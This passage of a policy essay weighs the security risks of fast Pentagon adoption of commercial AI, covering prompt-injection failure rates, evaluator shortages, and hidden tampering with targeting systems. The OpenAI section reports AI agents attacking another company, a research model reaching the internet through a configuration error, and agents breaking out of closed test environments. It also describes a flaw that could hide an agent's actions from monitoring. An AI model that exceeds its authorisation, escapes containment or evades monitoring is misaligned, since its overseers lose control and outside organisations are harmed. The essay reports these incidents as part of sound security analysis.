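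### Civilian models in military systems

Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies sell to everyone. A military that builds on one also depends on the company's data and suppliers. Attackers can study the public version and try what they learn on the military one. Their paper cites the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

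They also object that AI companies demonstrate safety with general benchmarks and red-team exercises, which set no limit on failures for a particular use. In traditional engineering, somebody first sets such a limit, and the maker then has to show that the system stays within it. On one common scale, a protection at the lowest level may fail in 1 to 10 percent of the cases where it is needed, and one at the highest level in no more than 0.01 percent.

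If every attempted prompt injection counts as a case where protection is needed, the best model in the second public contest, with a failure rate of 0.5 percent, would reach the second-lowest level, and the worst, at 8.5 percent, would reach the lowest. The comparison is rough because the scale assumes that failures happen by chance, but attackers repeat whatever works.

One argument for commercial models is that wide civilian use brings scrutiny. That scrutiny helps the military only if the resulting fixes reach its own version. The Pentagon's 30-day target might speed up that process.

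### More models than evaluators

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon removed barriers without building enough capacity to evaluate what it then let in. They do not oppose speed, and they thought many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its Claude model, the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not add evaluators and test facilities to match.

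If each vendor releases four models a year and a team needs three weeks to evaluate one, a single vendor's models would take the team 12 weeks a year. Eight vendors' models would take 96 weeks, so the Pentagon would need a second team or shorter evaluations. Kane and Chaudhry noted that June's presidential memorandum made assurance one of its pillars without naming an office to do the work or directing money to it.

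A GAO report of 14 October 2026 found a similar shortage. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

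GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the figures are better evidence of weak oversight than of weak security, because none of them shows that an attacker could break in.

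Haste may not have caused the staff shortage either. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while their office was being reorganised, although they also said other priorities had kept the council from meeting. Annett and Giordano (2026) do point to haste, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that competition can make institutions less willing to tolerate deep evaluation.

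The Pentagon may also be slower in practice than its orders suggest. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz had the opposite worry to theirs, that American companies would lead in AI while bureaucracy and budgeting held the government back in using it.

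### Mistakes that nobody sees

Kallberg argues on C4ISRNET that the military may not notice when an attacker has manipulated its targeting AI. People notice when a missile repeatedly misses its target. But if an attacker has made the AI label an empty barn as a command post, the missile hits the barn and the strike looks like a success. In a large war, with no troops nearby to inspect the ruins, the military might not discover the error for weeks, or until the war is over. Meanwhile it wastes weapons and may reveal its positions by firing them.

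Such a delay does more harm when strikes are frequent. During the American campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry, commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that pace, if tampering misdirected 2 percent of strikes and took three weeks to discover, more than 140 strikes would be affected. There is no report that anybody tampered with the system.

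Militaries can also check strikes with drones and satellites, so Kallberg's worst case requires those checks to fail too. They may fail if a picture shows a destroyed building but not what was inside, or if the analysts trust the AI too much. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, called this excessive trust "automation bias", the tendency of overconfident users to stop looking for errors. Danzig thought keeping humans in the loop brings little benefit, and less over time.

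Leaks can also go unnoticed. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, Cody (2026) warned that a convenient chatbot gradually makes people careless about what they type into it. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by then, and each account gives an attacker another possible way in. Cody acknowledged that there had been no catastrophic breach.

### Why an army might be more careful

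Horowitz observed that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, and suggested that a greater risk of failure might make them more cautious with AI. He was writing about nuclear forces, and admitted that evidence there is scarce. Militaries also have experience with automation. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

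Scharre agreed that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust and secure equipment. They often accept a product that is heavier or less convenient than the civilian version because it will survive rougher treatment.

However, these reasons did not make the weapons in GAO's 2018 audit secure. Scharre's article suggests why they might not be enough. Militaries are used to accidents, which accounted for nearly 32 percent of American service members' deaths from 2006 to 2020. In peacetime they also get little of the feedback that a market gives a firm, so a weapon may serve for years before a capable enemy attacks it. But militaries can be careful when they insist on it. The US Navy's submarine force, for example, follows strict procedures and has had very few accidents.

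Horowitz thinks that both sides may be right at different times. Early on, people expect more of a technology than it can do, and later they may trust it less than it deserves. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes the researchers Geist and Lohn, who expected the greatest danger immediately after AI makes something new possible. The paper argues that intense rivalry can tempt states to deploy a technology before this "break-in period" is over. Attacks may peak later than mistakes, since people tend to find vulnerabilities in new software slowly at first.

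In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz cautioned against universal claims about new technologies. Their effects depend on the same things that shape military power elsewhere, such as what each side already has.

### Contracts, laws and closed networks

The Pentagon can require security in a contract, test the product and refuse to accept it, whereas no single customer could have told Microsoft how to build Windows. Having eight AI vendors instead of one gives the Pentagon more bargaining power, because it can reject one model and use another.

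The experience with secure computers in the 1980s is a warning, because the buyer set detailed terms and then bought something cheaper. AI vendors also have many civilian customers, and the smaller the Pentagon's share of their sales, the less reason they have to redesign a model for it. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, holds the companies responsible for protecting their models. Holding a company responsible will change its incentives only if it loses money or business when it fails to protect its models.

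Laws, independent tests and closed networks are supposed to hold defence AI to a minimum standard of security that early app developers never faced. Some of these safeguards are more binding than others. A statute binds even the Barrier Removal Board, but the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told KJZZ that a memo is not a department instruction.

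Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, a commander responsible for cyber defence, was worried about enemies using AI agents and warned that the Pentagon's networks themselves may need work (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*).

### What waiting costs

Delaying defence AI can also kill people. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy argued that the Pentagon must "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI, or the United States could lose its military superiority to China. According to Lawfare, Vice President Vance went further, warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China.

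Delaying an AI tool to secure it can leave other systems less secure. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports an Army officer's claim that an AI agent his team built cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. If a unit did this task once a week, its specialists would spend an extra 1,105 hours on it during a 13-week delay, some of which they might otherwise have spent defending networks.

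Suppose an AI tool warns soldiers of approaching drones and saves two lives a month. Delaying it three months for security work would then mean six more deaths. Suppose also that a successful attack on the tool would kill 60 people, and that the work cuts the chance of one from 15 to 5 percent. This saves six lives on average, the same number as the delay loses, so waiting is justified only if the work cuts the risk by more than 10 percentage points.

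An official who has such figures can go ahead without being negligent, but getting them requires testing. Four crashes during the Osprey's development killed 30 people, and Scharre stressed that nobody at the Pentagon had decided the aircraft was worth that many lives. Officials did not know the risk, partly because they had skipped the tests. Flournoy's position is compatible with Scharre's, since she co-led a 2020 study on how the Pentagon could test AI better.

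Officials also have options between full use and none. They could give the drone alarm to a few units first, or run it alongside the older system until testers finish evaluating it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, a leading supplier and one of the vendors on GenAI.mil, stopped some work for security reasons in 2026 despite intense competition. Axios reported that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September the company paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay within its instructions and authorisation as well as OpenAI wanted.

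The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company made repairs, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

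On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses at OpenAI that they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

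OpenAI resumed releasing models on 27 October, when it offered GPT-6.1 Terra to paying subscribers and charged developers half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI judged that Terra meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which means roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra has the same protections as the company's flagship. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, nearly two months after OpenAI held back the earlier version and days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

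The pauses show that competition does not always prevent delay. They are weaker evidence that suppliers will delay before something goes wrong, because OpenAI stopped only after its agents had broken out. It has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. OpenAI was also trying to control its own AI, not to protect a product from attackers. A pause before a model's public release would not count against the Pentagon's 30-day target.

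### How closely the conditions match

| Condition | Early internet, industrial control and apps | Defence AI | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from speed | Vendors, developers, and operators who save labour | Vendors, officials ranked by speed, and troops who need the system | Partly |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly customers and outsiders | Troops, and civilians near a strike | Yes for vendors, no for the military as a whole |
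| Whether the buyer can see quality | Rarely | For missing logins, but not reliably for backdoors | Partly |
| Whether one buyer sets the terms | No, though Apple and Google could for apps | Largely for weapons, less for commercial models | Less than it seems |
| Whether a retrofit is possible | Quick for apps, slow for pump controllers | Quick for a central chatbot, slow for a missile | Yes |
| Whether attackers are already active | Few at first | Yes, including foreign states | No |

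In the economic model, a firm rushes when it expects to gain more from being early than it will itself lose from the added harm. A military that bears nearly all the harm should therefore wait more often than a software firm. But a vendor may lose little more than future sales if a flaw in its product kills people, and a project leader who reports on speed every month may have moved to another post before anyone finds the flaw. If these people decide how much security work to do, the military's losses will influence them only as far as their contracts and promotions depend on those losses.

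Like the fully liable firm in the worked example, a military that bore all the harm might still rush if being first were valuable enough. Governments would hardly count a rival's loss as a harm.

The Pentagon can examine a product more closely than a browser user could, but secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to check the Pentagon's judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that companies keep their models secret and the military then classifies how it uses them. An outside researcher can download an app and find a faulty certificate check, but cannot inspect a targeting system this way.

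How hard a system is to retrofit depends on its hardware and on how much people rely on it. Technicians can replace the model behind a chatbot in a day, but a headquarters that has cut its planning staff because AI does their work cannot easily switch the AI off for repairs. CNAS cites the insecurity of digital systems as proof that regaining control of a technology after people depend on it is "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible".

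Defence AI differs most clearly from the civilian cases in having active enemies. Defence officials cannot now claim, as the internet's designers plausibly could, that they did not expect attacks. But an intelligence service that finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret until a war, whereas the Slammer worm made the flaw it exploited impossible to overlook.

### Telling a repeat from a break

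Some future events would help to decide between the two sides.

| What to look for | Suggests a repeat | Suggests a break |
|---|---|---|
| A model fails an attack test near the 30-day limit | Officials deploy it anyway, without new restrictions | They hold it back or limit what it can do |
| The Barrier Removal Board considers a security rule | It waives the rule to save time | It keeps the rule or finds an equally strong check |
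| The Pentagon signs new AI contracts | They ask for security in general terms | They set requirements that testers can check |
| A red team tests a system for the second time | Most of the known flaws remain | Developers have fixed most of them |
| The AI office ranks its projects | Only speed and use count | Security results count too |

Other signs would be misleading. A few years without a known breach would prove little, because outsiders could not tell a hidden compromise from no compromise. A successful prompt injection would not show that anyone had rushed, since nobody yet knows how to prevent it reliably. The missed July demonstrations are ambiguous too, because officials may have been fixing security problems or the projects may not have worked.

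Comparing fast-track AI projects with slower ones that do similar jobs would be more informative. The test office could give the same red team the same number of days with each project. It would have to count the flaws that existing methods could have prevented separately from those that nobody can yet fix. More preventable flaws in the fast projects would support Kallberg, while equal numbers would suggest a cause other than haste. The office could publish the totals without naming the systems, as GAO did in 2018.

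Even then, the fast projects might differ in other ways, such as having less experienced contractors. Internal records could help settle the cause, for example by showing that a manager refused to give engineers two more weeks to add activity logs because of the monthly speed report.
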